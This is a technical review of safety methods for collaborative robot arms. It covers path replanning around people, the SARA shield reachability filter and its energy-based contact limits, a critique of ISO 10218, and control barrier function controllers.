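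In a test on a six-joint robot arm, cameras tracked a person's right arm. When the person came very close, the robot stood still for about 1.5 seconds while the planner searched, then completed its motion along a new path. With the request switched off, the robot stayed stuck until the person left.

The threshold is a crude way to decide when to replan. An arm running at 30 per cent of its planned speed along the entire path would never trigger replanning. The planning layer also ignores the separation rule's speed limits, so a new path might be collision-free but still slow. To choose well, a planner has to estimate how much the person would delay the arm on each path.

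### Estimating the delay on each route

Faroni and colleagues build this estimate into the cost function of their 2022 planner. For each posture on a route, they divide the arm's normal speed towards the person by the speed the separation rule allows. This gives a time-dilation factor, λ, which they set to 1 wherever the arm doesn't need to slow down. To get the cost of a route, they multiply each segment's normal time by its λ and add the results.

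If the direct route across the bench normally takes two seconds, but the arm has to run at a third of its speed for half of the route, the trip takes 1 + 3 = 4 seconds. A longer detour that takes three seconds without any slowing is faster.

The person's position is usually uncertain, so the planner divides the workspace into small cells and gives each a probability that the person occupies it. If the person occupies several cells, the cell with the largest λ determines the speed. Suppose one cell has a probability of 0.5 and a λ of 3, another has a probability of 0.4 and a λ of 2, and λ is 1 when both are empty. The expected λ is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

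Faroni and colleagues tested the planner on 100 simulated tasks, six times each. With a stationary person, its paths were on average 30 per cent longer than those of a planner that minimised length, but the arm finished 19 per cent sooner. When the simulated person changed position, using the probabilities instead of a single assumed position raised the share of completed motions from 86 to 93 per cent and barely changed the time.

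They also had ten people assemble parts next to a real arm that was moving 16 objects into boxes. The arm took 135 seconds on average, compared with 166 with the shortest-path planner. Much of this gain may have come from the planner's ability to choose which object to fetch next. To save computing time, the version in this test considered only the slowdown at the end of each route. The experiment is therefore better evidence for fetching objects away from the person first than for taking detours around the person.

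In all these tests, the planner chose a route before the arm started moving. If the person then moved into its path, the arm could only slow down.

### Switching routes during the motion

MARSHA, the replanner in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, uses almost the same estimate but updates the route while the arm is moving. In the tests, it started with the current path and two alternatives to the same goal. Up to five times a second, it takes the person's latest position, recalculates λ at several postures along each segment, and searches for connections from the current path to the alternatives.

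Calculating λ is slow, so MARSHA avoids it where it can. Since λ is never below 1, a motion's estimated time is never less than its unhindered time. The planner can therefore ignore any posture if a route through it couldn't beat the best known route even with nobody there. It also delays calculating λ for a new connection until that connection completes a route.

MARSHA switches routes when its search finds one with a lower estimated time. It has no threshold like the 0.2 that Pupa and colleagues use. A separate safety module enforces the real speed limit, as with the planner of Faroni and colleagues.

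The tests compared MARSHA with a system that only slowed the arm and with a replanner that looked for the shortest collision-free path. A person, or a mannequin in simulation, worked at the arm's table for 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Each method had 50 simulated runs and 20 real runs per duration. In the 20-second simulations, MARSHA cut the time to reach the goal by about 60 per cent. The shortest-path replanner did poorly because its routes kept bringing the arm close to the person, where the safety module stopped it.

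The figure of 60 per cent depends heavily on the choice of 20 seconds. Pupa and colleagues chose not to compare execution times because, without replanning, the robot's time depends on how long the person stays. In the real runs the arm moved at only 30 per cent of its maximum speed, and the advantage shrank because the person often left before the arm reached the new part of its route.

The results also depend on the safety settings. MARSHA was tested with 16 combinations of margin, reaction time, walking speed and braking rate. Under the most conservative ones, it did no better than simple slowing, because no route stayed far enough from the person. The main tests used the settings from the worked example for ISO 10218, which require the arm to be stationary whenever it is within 0.49 metres of the person. On a bench where the cup travels only 1.2 metres, there may be no route that keeps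 the arm that far away.

Some controllers change a robot's path without searching for a new one. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), simulated springs and dampers push the arm away from the person's hand, and push harder when the hand approaches quickly. This does not by itself enforce the protective separation distance, and the paper reports how long the arm was closer than that. The paper calculates that distance by assuming a maximum human speed of 0.8 metres per second, half the usual figure.

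Changing the path can create problems unrelated to the person. If an engineer has checked that the cup's path goes around the laptop, changing only the robot's speed keeps the cup on that path. But MARSHA's cost function includes only estimated time, so when the person blocks the checked path, the replanner may well send the cup over the keyboard.

### How people react to a changed path

A rerouted arm waits less, but the worker may find its motion harder to predict. The few relevant studies suggest that people like a robot that keeps out of their way, as long as the detour is moderate.

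Zhao and Pan (2018), in *Considering Human Behavior in Motion Planning for Smooth Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked eight people to thread string through a small component while an arm carried an object past them. The arm took a direct path averaging 0.68 metres, a moderate detour of 0.76 metres or a wide detour of 1.11 metres. All eight preferred the moderate detour, and seven liked the direct path least. The eighth gave the wide detour the lowest score, saying it was too long to predict and made her hesitate. Another participant found the wide detour useful as a signal that the robot was moving, but most participants complained that they had to wait for it.

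The arm repeated the same path in all ten trials of a task, and people soon adapted to it. The results therefore apply to longer paths and provide little evidence about paths that change halfway through a motion.

In *PRO-MIND*, Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024) tested a robot that changed its motion as it moved. It curved its path away from the person, keeping a greater distance when the person seemed distracted or mentally strained, and adjusted its speed to the person's stress. Twenty-four people sorted objects for recycling with this robot and with two that followed fixed paths, one moving as fast as possible and the other as smoothly as possible.

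| Robot | Boxes per minute | Errors per box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed path, fastest | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| Fixed path, smoothest | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Adapted path and pace | 1.64 | 0.02 |

The smooth robot also had the lower error rate while following a fixed path, so that rate is not evidence for changing the path. Errors also included failing to put an object down before the robot came for it, which is more likely with a fast robot. The comfort and safety ratings are more informative. Participants rated the adaptive robot above both others, even though it worked more than three times as fast as the smooth one, so slowness cannot explain that preference. Eight people said the robots on fixed paths came too close, while only one found the adapted path too long. Participants reported about the same workload with the adaptive robot as with the smooth one.

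*Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 16 people built Lego models next to a robot arm. In one condition, the arm slowed as they approached and steered around them at close range. In the other, it followed a fixed path at full speed. Fifteen people preferred the adaptive arm, and the average workload score was 8.36 with it, compared with 9.65 in the fixed condition. But the adaptive arm moved about a third more slowly on average, so the study cannot separate the effect of the path from that of the speed. Only two participants mentioned predictability. One preferred the constant path and speed for that reason, and the other found the adaptive arm more predictable.

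None of these three studies directly measured how well people could predict where the arm would go next, for example by stopping it halfway and asking them. The worry about unpredictable paths is therefore based on a general argument and a few individual comments. The evidence that people tolerate changing paths comes from short laboratory sessions.

One compromise would be to restrict the replanner to a few fixed routes. Workers could learn them, since Zhao and Pan's participants adapted to a repeated path within several trials, and an engineer could check in advance that none passes over the laptop. The arm would still have to wait whenever the person blocked every route.

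## SARA shield: checking every possible human movement before each step

Planners such as MARSHA choose a route and leave a separate safety module to enforce the limits along the way. SARA shield (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis), from the Technical University of Munich, is one such module. It is a safety filter that checks each motion another program proposes and replaces any it cannot show to be safe.

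*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, by Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, describes SARA shield, a filter designed to work without knowing the robot's path in advance. It checks only the next few milliseconds of motion and the braking that might follow, whereas Fujii and Pham's method has to process the whole path before the arm moves. SARA shield also permits contact with a person, as long as the arm's kinetic energy is below limits meant to prevent pain and injury.

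### One cycle of the shield

On the team's robot, a six-joint Schunk arm, the control system ran about 167 times a second, so each step lasted 6 milliseconds. In every cycle, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the first step of the motion that the planner proposes. This step is the intended trajectory.
2. It appends a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a complete stop from the end of that step.
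3. It calculates all the space that each part of the person's body and each link of the arm could occupy until the arm has stopped.
4. It checks whether a body part could touch a link that is still moving with too much energy.
5. If the motion passes, the arm carries out the intended step. Otherwise the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

Step 3 uses reachable sets, which contain every state that a person or robot could be in during an interval, under stated limits on their motion. Computing these sets exactly is generally impossible, so the shield computes larger sets that are certain to contain them. The shield may therefore slow the arm unnecessarily, but it won't miss a possible collision.

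The person's assumed top speed is 1.6 metres per second, as in the standard's separation formula. In a 2017 forerunner of the shield, *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, Beckert, Pereira and Althoff enclosed the forearm in a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends). Its radius starts at 0.1 metres and grows by 1.6 metres for every second ahead that the check covers.

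Suppose the arm at the bench moves towards the person's forearm at 0.6 metres per second and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 0.24 seconds, and the check covers this time plus the intended step, a total of 0.246 seconds. In that time the capsule's radius grows to 0.49 metres and the arm travels 0.08 metres. Ignoring measurement errors and delays, the arm may take the step only if it is at least 0.57 metres from the centre line of the forearm. The shield's calculations took 0.41 milliseconds on average.

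The failsafe trajectory follows the same path as the proposed motion. Beckert and colleagues stop the arm by slowing it along that path and return it to full speed once the check succeeds again. When a person stayed close in their tests, the check alternated rapidly between safe and unsafe, which slowed the arm just enough. The arm did not shake, because its acceleration never jumped.

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) lets the failsafe trajectory brake as hard as the robot's manufacturer allows, so braking may spill the water even though it keeps the cup on its planned path.

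### Why the arm stays safe

Thumm and Althoff built their version of the shield to supervise a learned policy. It stops the arm before any contact, and they argue by induction that it keeps people safe for as long as it runs.

The arm starts at rest, which is assumed to be safe. Suppose that at the start of some step the arm has a failsafe trajectory that passed the check. If the next step and a new failsafe trajectory from the end of that step also pass, the arm takes the step. If they don't, the arm follows the failsafe trajectory it already has. In both cases it has a verified way to stop, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

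The older failsafe trajectory remains valid even though the person has moved since the check, because the person's reachable set in that check already covered every permitted movement until the arm stops. The shield only needs to look ahead a fraction of a second, since a stationary arm can wait indefinitely.

The argument relies on a stopped arm being safe, a premise Thumm and Althoff take from the standard's rules on speed and separation monitoring. This is reasonable for an arm bolted to a bench, but not for a humanoid robot that falls over when it stops. Even a bolted arm can hurt someone who runs into a blade it is holding, and an arm that stops while pressing on a hand keeps the hand trapped. The 2022 version avoids trapping a hand by stopping before any contact. SARA shield permits contact, so it has to check whether the person could pull free.

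### Trapped or free to move

Under SARA shield, a robot link may touch a body part if the link's kinetic energy is below a limit. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the link, and whether the contact is constrained or unconstrained.

The shield starts by assuming that a body part could be trapped if its reachable set touches both the arm and a fixed object such as the bench, or two links of the arm. At a bench this would make most contacts constrained, so the shield also looks for reasons to rule trapping out:

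- The gap is wider than the body part. The system uses body measurements that 95 per cent of people do not exceed, and someone has to inform it if a larger person is working there.
- Every point on the link is moving away from the object. Checking the nearest point is not enough, because the other end of a turning link may be closing in.
- The robot's construction prevents those two links from pinching anything.

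If two body parts could touch, such as one hand resting on the other, the shield adds their diameters and uses the lower of their two trapping limits.

While the robot carries the cup 30 centimetres above the bench, a person's forearm underneath has room to move. As the robot lowers the cup, the gap becomes small enough to trap the forearm, and the stricter limit applies.

An energy limit E corresponds to a speed of √(2E/m), where m is the arm's effective mass at the point of contact. Thumm and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms for their arm in one experiment. The table uses that mass to convert their energy limits for a hand into speeds.

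| Shape that hits the hand | Limit if trapped | Speed if trapped | Limit if free | Speed if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Sharp edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.65 m/s |

The "sharp edge" is the corner of a tetrahedron, so it is more like a point than a blade. For this shape, the energy limit is about 19 times higher when the hand is free, so the allowed speed is about 4.3 (√19) times higher. The real shield may slow the arm further because it counts the energy of the arm's motion in every direction, including motion that would not drive the edge into the hand.

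The classification also affects how close the arm can come before it has to slow down. In the earlier example, the arm had to be at least 0.57 metres from the forearm to continue at 0.6 metres per second, because it had to stop before any contact. If its gripper has a sharp edge and the forearm could be trapped, the arm only has to slow to 0.10 metres per second before contact, and 0.51 metres is enough. If the forearm is free to move, the same arm only has to slow to 0.42 metres per second, and 0.27 metres is enough. Permitting contact therefore reduces the required distance only slightly unless the shield can also rule out trapping.

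*Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes an earlier contact mode that slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses the new limits outside the shield, to assess the motions of a deployed robot. It reports a peak energy of 0.295 joules in unconstrained blunt contact, below the limit of 0.49 joules for the hand.

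### The evidence behind the limits

According to the table, an arm may hit a free hand at up to 0.65 metres per second with a thin metal sheet, but at only 0.48 with a blunt surface. The limits for sharp and blunt contact are based on evidence about different kinds of harm, so the higher limit does not mean that sheet metal is gentler than padding.

The limits for blunt contact come from ISO 10218 and mark the onset of pain. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, traces the underlying requirements to a project at their research institute that led to ISO/TS 15066. The limits for sharp contact come mainly from experiments on animal tissue. Researchers cannot measure the onset of pain in dead tissue, so they looked for cuts and deeper injuries, which require a harder impact.

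To study trapped hands, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped weights with aluminium tips 351 times onto pigs' dew claws, which resemble human fingers, and 117 times onto chicken drumsticks. Three repeats per setting were too few for a statistical analysis, and they could not identify bruises. They also note that heat treatment during slaughter makes pig skin tougher.

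They then had a robot hit trapped claws with a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second and with a circuit board at 0.2. The screwdriver left imprints in 8 of 16 hits and the board in all 13, but neither cut the skin.

To study impacts on free hands, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, mounted pig feet on one pendulum and hit them with another 720 times. At speeds below 0.5 metres per second, the sharp edge never cut the skin when the pendulum with the foot had an effective mass of 2.6 kilograms, about that of a hand and forearm. When they raised this to 6.4 kilograms, to represent a whole arm, the edge cut the skin in 16.7 per cent of impacts. SARA shield uses a lower limit of 0.2 joules for the upper arm and chest but keeps 0.375 joules for the hand. The hand limit may be too high when someone braces their arm, because the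 hand then recoils less easily.

Both studies used perpendicular impacts, but many real contacts are glancing. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested 1,080 glancing impacts. Injuries more serious than an imprint occurred in 11 per cent of impacts at 45 degrees and 19 per cent at 70 degrees. Glancing impacts needed more than twice as much energy to injure as the perpendicular impacts in the earlier studies, so limits based on perpendicular impacts are probably cautious for glancing ones.

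In their 2026 study, Kirschner and colleagues estimate the injury threshold for a glancing sharp edge at 0.78 joules. But the lowest energy they tested with that edge was about 0.72 joules, so the experiment could not have found a much lower threshold, and they call for tests at lower energies. Their thresholds are fifth percentiles, so some injuries occur below them. They expect human thresholds to be equal to or lower than those of pigs.

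All the animal experiments used substitutes for hands and fingers. SARA shield also applies the results to the chest and the rest of the arm, on the assumption that the skin there is similar to a dew claw's.

### What the paper criticises in ISO 10218

Thumm and colleagues argue that the simple contact rules in ISO 10218 do not guarantee safety. They cite the 2024 final draft of Part 2.

One target is the draft's mass model, which assumes that half of the robot's total mass acts on the person in a collision. The effective mass depends on the arm's posture, the direction of motion and the point of contact. In their screwdriver test, Kirschner and colleagues found a posture with an effective mass of only 1.50 kilograms. The model can also underestimate the effective mass. An arm stretched out straight can hit like a much heavier object, because its joints can't easily fold when it is pushed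 back along its length.

The paper also criticises the reduced-speed mode, which it describes as treating any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy. This is well below the limit for blunt contact with a hand, but above the 0.11-joule limit for a face and more than six times the limit for a sharp edge against a trapped hand. An arm with an effective mass above about 16 kilograms would exceed even the blunt limit for a hand.

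According to Beckert and colleagues, the speed was originally justified in the 2011 edition as giving people time to get out of the way or stop the robot. It was not an estimate of how hard a robot can safely hit someone.

The contact measurements that the 2025 edition requires should reveal a badly wrong mass estimate, but only for the contacts that someone tested. Such testing works better for an arm that repeats a few programmed motions than for the autonomous arms SARA shield is meant for, whose planners can put them in a new posture at any time.

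### How much of its speed the arm keeps

To compare methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks in the robot's workspace, such as building a tower of blocks and driving in screws. Each task lasted three minutes, which gave 30 trials. The team then simulated the arm moving back and forth between two places on the table next to these recorded people. They measured how much of its motion the arm completed compared with a run without any safety system. These are the results for a blunt gripper:

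| Method | Motion completed | Proven safe under the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop before contact, using reachable sets | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapped | 82.3% | Yes |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming a still person | 83.4% | No |
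| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The fixed stopping zone, like a light curtain, suits cells that people rarely enter, so it was bound to do badly here. Stopping based on reachable sets is a fairer comparison because it uses the same information about the person and differs mainly in forbidding contact.

The arm completed 92.5 per cent with contact classification and 82.3 per cent without it. The lower figure is puzzling because the paper's limits for blunt contact are the same whether the person is trapped or free, so classification should make little difference with a blunt gripper. The rule that applies the lowest limit to body parts that could touch might explain part of the gap, but the size of its effect is unclear. Classification has an obvious benefit with sharp grippers.

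The arm stood still while the team recorded the participants, so the participants had no reason to flinch or move out of its way. A second experiment put a user doing the same tasks next to a moving arm with a sharp-edged gripper shape. The arm completed 93.7 per cent of its unrestricted motion with SARA shield and 55.9 per cent when it had to stop before contact. These figures are close to the simulated ones, which suggests that the recordings were a reasonable basis for estimating efficiency. They don't measure whether people are comfortable with an arm that barely slows as it passes their hands.

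### Measuring the collisions

The team also checked that the arm stays within its limits when it hits something. To test collisions with trapped body parts, they had the arm strike a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of a hand, lower arm, upper arm, chest or face. They made five measurements for each body part with each of four gripper shapes, and none exceeded the force limit derived from the corresponding energy. They entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the tests show that the shield slows the arm enough once it has the right position, but not whether the sensors can supply that position.

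In the free-contact tests, the arm struck a pendulum, and the team used the height of the swing to calculate how much energy the pendulum received. They set the shield to five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and used pendulums of 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms. The pendulum's energy always stayed below the limit.

This is weak evidence because the arm may have carried more than the permitted energy even though the pendulum received less. Thumm and colleagues reason that the arm's energy cannot have exceeded the pendulum's, but conservation of energy implies the reverse, since the pendulum can only receive energy that the arm had. In a perfectly elastic collision, a pendulum matching the arm's effective mass would take up nearly all of the arm's energy. At higher speeds, however, the readings fell far below the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suspect that the collisions were not elastic.

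### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof depends on assumptions, including that the arm follows its planned trajectory to within a known error. In 2022, Thumm and Althoff assumed that it follows the trajectory exactly. SARA shield adds a margin for the error, but someone still has to establish how large the error can get. The experiments used a standard feedback controller, and the paper cites earlier work on how to prove such a bound. If the gripper picks up something heavier than the robot's model accounts for, both the braking distance and the kinetic energy could exceed the calculated values.

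The shield also assumes that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second. When Beckert and colleagues tried this limit with people who moved faster, it was not always clear whether the arm stopped before a person could have reached it. When the researchers instead allowed for every movement the human body can make, people had to stand two to three metres away to avoid delaying the arm.

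Their solution combined the two models. The arm had to stop in time for a person moving at up to 1.6 metres per second. It also had to slow below a set speed, 0.25 or 0.1 metres per second in their tests, before someone moving in any physically possible way could reach it. SARA shield uses only the 1.6 metres per second limit. Thumm and Althoff's 2022 version used 2 metres per second and cited the same standard, ISO 13855. At that speed, a person can move ten centimetres further in a quarter of a second than at 1.6 metres per second.

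The energy calculation, by contrast, assumes that people do not actively move into a painful contact, so it takes the collision speed to be no higher than the arm's own speed. Most methods that limit power and force make this assumption, but people reach for things without looking. Suppose the sharp edge moves at the permitted 0.42 metres per second and a free hand comes towards it at 1.6. They meet at 2.02 metres per second, and an arm hitting a still hand at that speed would have about 23 times the permitted energy.

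Preventing sustained pressure on a trapped body part requires a separate mechanism, because the shield limits only the first half-second of a contact. In the force tests, a sensor on the gripper detected the contact and the arm reacted within 100 milliseconds, but a sensor there would not detect a hand trapped under the arm's elbow. Thumm and colleagues say that other reaction schemes could provide this protection, and cite *Safe Robot Reflexes* (2025), which classifies the ways a robot can respond to contact. In an installation that relies on the shield, this mechanism would need to be as dependable as the shield, or the arm could keep pressing on a trapped person.

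The shield classifies contacts using a map of the fixed objects a person could be trapped against, and this map does not change over time. If someone puts a heavy toolbox on the bench, a hand could be trapped between the toolbox and the gripper, but the shield might still classify the hand as free and allow a speed of 0.42 metres per second instead of 0.10.

Finally, the shield needs the person's position, with known limits on the error and delay. The Munich experiments used motion-capture systems. In 2017, the person had to wear eight groups of markers, and the tracking software could not run on a real-time computer. Beckert and colleagues assumed a delay of 5 milliseconds, based partly on the manufacturer's figures.

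Few factories could ask workers to wear markers all day. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces the shield's calculation of the person's reachable set with predictions from cameras. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that draws a region around each prediction large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds with that probability, rather than covering every movement below a speed limit. So far, this version only stops the arm before contact.

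## A 2026 controller that builds the separation rule into every motion command

SARA shield either allows a proposed motion or brakes the arm along its planned path. A controller can also apply the separation rule earlier, while calculating the motor commands, so the arm can slow down, move aside or do both. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) built two such controllers and compared them with a conventional speed limiter, using simulations and a six-joint UR10e arm. Their preferred version got far more work done than the limiter. But they conclude that it "mathematically guarantees safety", which conflicts with their own recordings from the real arm.

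### How fast the safety margin may shrink

Both controllers use a control barrier function, which is a function h of the current state that is zero or positive whenever the state counts as safe. Here h is a distance. The controller predicts how close the person and the arm would get if the arm braked to a stop, and subtracts a margin C of 0.25 metres:

h = d_min − C

If h is 0.1 metres, the arm could brake now and stay at least 0.35 metres from the person, provided the prediction is right. If h is negative, the predicted gap is smaller than the 0.25-metre margin. The predicted gap shrinks to zero, meaning contact, only when h reaches −0.25 metres.

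Every command must also satisfy a limit on how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ, called the gain, is 9.65 per second in the preferred controller. When h is 0.1 metres, it may fall at up to 0.97 metres per second, and when h is 0.01 metres, at up to a tenth of that rate. Even if h always falls as fast as the condition allows, it halves every 0.07 seconds and never reaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain that some earlier methods did not let h fall at all, which is stricter than safety requires. The newer condition leaves the arm almost free while h is large. If h becomes negative, the right-hand side of the condition becomes positive, so the controller has to make h rise.

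When the person stands still, the condition becomes a limit on the arm's acceleration. If the arm approaches at speed v from a distance d, reacts in T seconds and brakes at a rate a, then h = d − vT − v²/(2a) − C. Let u be the arm's acceleration towards the person. The distance shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance grows at rate (T + v/a)u, so dh/dt = −v − (T + v/a)u. The condition then gives:

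u ≤ (γh − v)/(T + v/a)

Parma and colleagues use the same reaction time and braking rate as the worked example for ISO 10218, 0.15 seconds and 2.5 metres per second squared. For an arm moving towards a stationary person at 0.6 metres per second, the limits are:

| h | Fastest permitted fall in h | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.97 m/s | May speed up at up to 0.94 m/s² |
| 0.05 m | 0.48 m/s | Must brake at 0.30 m/s² or more |
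| 0.02 m | 0.19 m/s | Must brake at 1.04 m/s² or more |
| 0 | 0 | Must brake at 1.54 m/s² or more |

The full controller calculates h for many pairs of points, each made up of one point on the arm and one of the 18 points that a camera tracks on the person's body. Each pair gives one inequality that is linear in the six joint accelerations. The controller solves an optimisation problem 500 times a second to find the joint accelerations that minimise a cost function while satisfying all these inequalities and the joint limits.

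### Predicting the closest approach

The conventional separation formula assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed, so the gap is smallest once the arm has stopped. Parma and colleagues instead assume that the person's current acceleration stays constant. Under this assumption, someone who is slowing down may be closest to the arm while it is still braking.

The gap shrinks while the person and the arm approach each other, so it can be smallest only at the start or end of the manoeuvre, or when the closing speed passes through zero. Parma and colleagues list 12 combinations of closing and separating, one of which cannot occur, and give the possible times of closest approach for the other 11.

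In one of these cases, the closing speed reaches zero while the arm is braking. Suppose a hand is 0.6 metres from the gripper, moving towards it at 0.4 metres per second and slowing at 2.5 metres per second squared. The gripper is moving towards the hand at 0.6 metres per second.

1. During the reaction time of 0.15 seconds, the gripper keeps its speed and the hand slows down. The closing speed falls from 1 to 0.625 metres per second, and the gap shrinks by 0.122 metres.
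2. The gripper then brakes as well, so the closing speed falls twice as fast. It reaches zero after another 0.125 seconds, in which the gap shrinks by 0.039 metres.
3. The gripper needs a further 0.115 seconds to stop, but by now the predicted hand is withdrawing faster than the gripper is approaching.

The smallest predicted gap is 0.6 − 0.122 − 0.039 = 0.439 metres, so h is 0.189 metres. The controller can permit the gripper's speed of 0.6 metres per second. The conventional formula assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and permits only 0.13 metres per second at this distance.

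Much of this gain depends on the hand continuing to slow and then moving back. If the hand keeps moving at 0.4 metres per second, the gap shrinks to 0.282 metres, which is still just above the margin. If it speeds up at 6 metres per second squared, the rate Fujii and Pham give for hands, it meets the gripper before the gripper stops.

An error of 6 metres per second squared in the predicted acceleration, sustained for the 0.39 seconds that this stop takes, puts the hand 0.46 metres from its predicted position. That is nearly twice the margin that Parma and colleagues argue absorbs such errors. They also argue that the controller recalculates the prediction 500 times a second, but this helps only as quickly as the sensors deliver new measurements and the arm can brake.

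Acceleration is also hard to measure. A camera records positions, and calculating acceleration from them magnifies any errors. At 60 frames a second, a one-millimetre error in the latest frame changes an unfiltered estimate by 3.6 metres per second squared. An earlier controller by Ferraguti and Talignani Landi tracked a person with two depth cameras and estimated the person's speed and acceleration with Kalman filters, which combine successive measurements with a model of the motion.

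Parma and colleagues adapted one of their two controllers from *A control barrier function approach for maximizing performance*, in which Ferraguti, Bertuletti and colleagues used a barrier function to limit the speed of contact. In their test, a robot arm repeated the same motion twice near a person's arm. The robot strayed further from its path the first time, partly because the estimated acceleration of the person's arm was higher. Errors in that estimate can therefore change where the robot goes as well as how fast it moves.

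### Laps completed and waypoints reached

Parma and colleagues ran three controllers in simulation for 15,000 seconds each, a little over four hours, on the same pick-and-place motion:

- The speed limiter keeps the arm on its path and slows it according to the conventional formula.
- The free filter picks the accelerations closest to those that an ordinary tracking controller requests. It may leave the path by any distance.
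- The path-bounded controller can slow the arm's progress along the path and can also leave the path, but only within a surrounding region called a tube.

The speed factor in the table is the arm's rate of progress as a fraction of the planned rate.

| Controller | Laps | Waypoints reached | Mean speed factor | Mean path error, simulated | Mean path error, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter | 41 | 100% | 0.15 | – | – |
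| Free filter | 994 | 62.91% | – | 3.84 cm | 2.32 cm |
| Path-bounded | 789 | 92.91% | 0.81 | 1.43 cm | 1.13 cm |

The free filter completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints. If each lap has the same number of waypoints, it reached the equivalent of every waypoint in 625 laps. The path-bounded controller reached the equivalent of every waypoint in 733, so it did more of the task despite completing fewer laps.

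Laps are a particularly poor measure for the free filter because it cannot slow its target, which keeps moving along the path at full speed while the arm follows as well as it can. The 994 laps are probably the number of times the target went round. Multiplying 994 by the path-bounded controller's speed factor of 0.81 gives 805 laps, close to the 789 it completed. The same calculation for the speed limiter gives 149 laps, far more than its 41, so its speed factor and lap count seem inconsistent.

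Both barrier-function controllers must satisfy the same type of safety constraint, but they choose differently among the accelerations it permits, so the share of waypoints they reach differs by 30 percentage points. The table doesn't show how often h became negative.

Compared with the free filter, the path-bounded controller reduced mean error by 63 per cent in simulation and by about half on the real arm. It is unclear how much the errors on the real arm varied, because the text gives standard deviations of 0.8 centimetres for the path-bounded controller and 2.9 for the free filter, while the accompanying figure gives 3.4 and 3.9.

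Comparison with the speed limiter's 41 laps overstates the benefit of barrier functions. The limiter apparently treated the person as always approaching at 1.6 metres per second, since the paper lists that speed among the settings, while the other two controllers used the person's actual movement. ISO 10218 allows measured speeds, so a limiter that used them would have been a fairer comparison, although it would still have had to wait whenever someone blocked the path.

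All three controllers ran in simulation with the same recordings of human movement, so the conditions were equal, but the recorded people could not react to the robot. A real person who saw the arm stop might step back and let it pass, which would help the limiter most. The free filter's detours took the arm into the person's part of the workspace, where a real worker might have flinched or stopped working.

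### When h becomes negative

In a test on the real arm with live tracking of a person, h repeatedly fell below zero. Parma and colleagues plot h against the gripper's speed relative to the person. In some of the intervals where h is negative, the gripper is moving away from the person, which they describe as a corrective motion. In others it is still moving towards the person, which they call potentially hazardous.

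In theory, h can never become negative if it starts at or above zero and every command satisfies the condition. If h is negative, the condition requires it to rise, but it kept falling in the hazardous intervals. So the guarantee did not hold in this test.

Parma and colleagues attribute these intervals to the arm's acceleration limits. When the person suddenly moves towards the arm, the predicted gap can shrink within a single update, but the arm cannot change speed that quickly. At the assumed braking rate, it loses only 5 millimetres per second of speed in each 2-millisecond cycle, so an arm approaching at 0.6 metres per second needs 0.24 seconds to stop before it can reverse. This matches the plot, where the arm brakes during the hazardous intervals and often moves away afterwards.

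They suggest increasing C to allow for errors in the person's estimated speed and acceleration. A larger margin would make contact less likely but leave the arm less room to work, and h would still fall below zero whenever someone moved faster than the margin allowed for.

When h is just below zero, the predicted gap is still almost 0.25 metres, so a negative h does not mean that the arm hit anyone. The results are stronger evidence that the controller reacts sensibly to failed predictions than that it prevents them.

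### When no command satisfies every constraint

The theorem behind control barrier functions assumes that a command satisfying the condition always exists. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, complains that many robotics papers never check this. Kim calls h only a candidate barrier function until someone shows that the robot's real motors can satisfy the condition everywhere in the supposedly safe set. If they cannot, the optimisation has no solution somewhere in that set, and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

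In *On the Degree of Safety*, Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) distinguish two causes. In the first, the set is sound but engineers have chosen an unsuitable function or gain, which they can change. In the second, the set includes states from which no command can keep the robot safe, so changing the gain cannot help.

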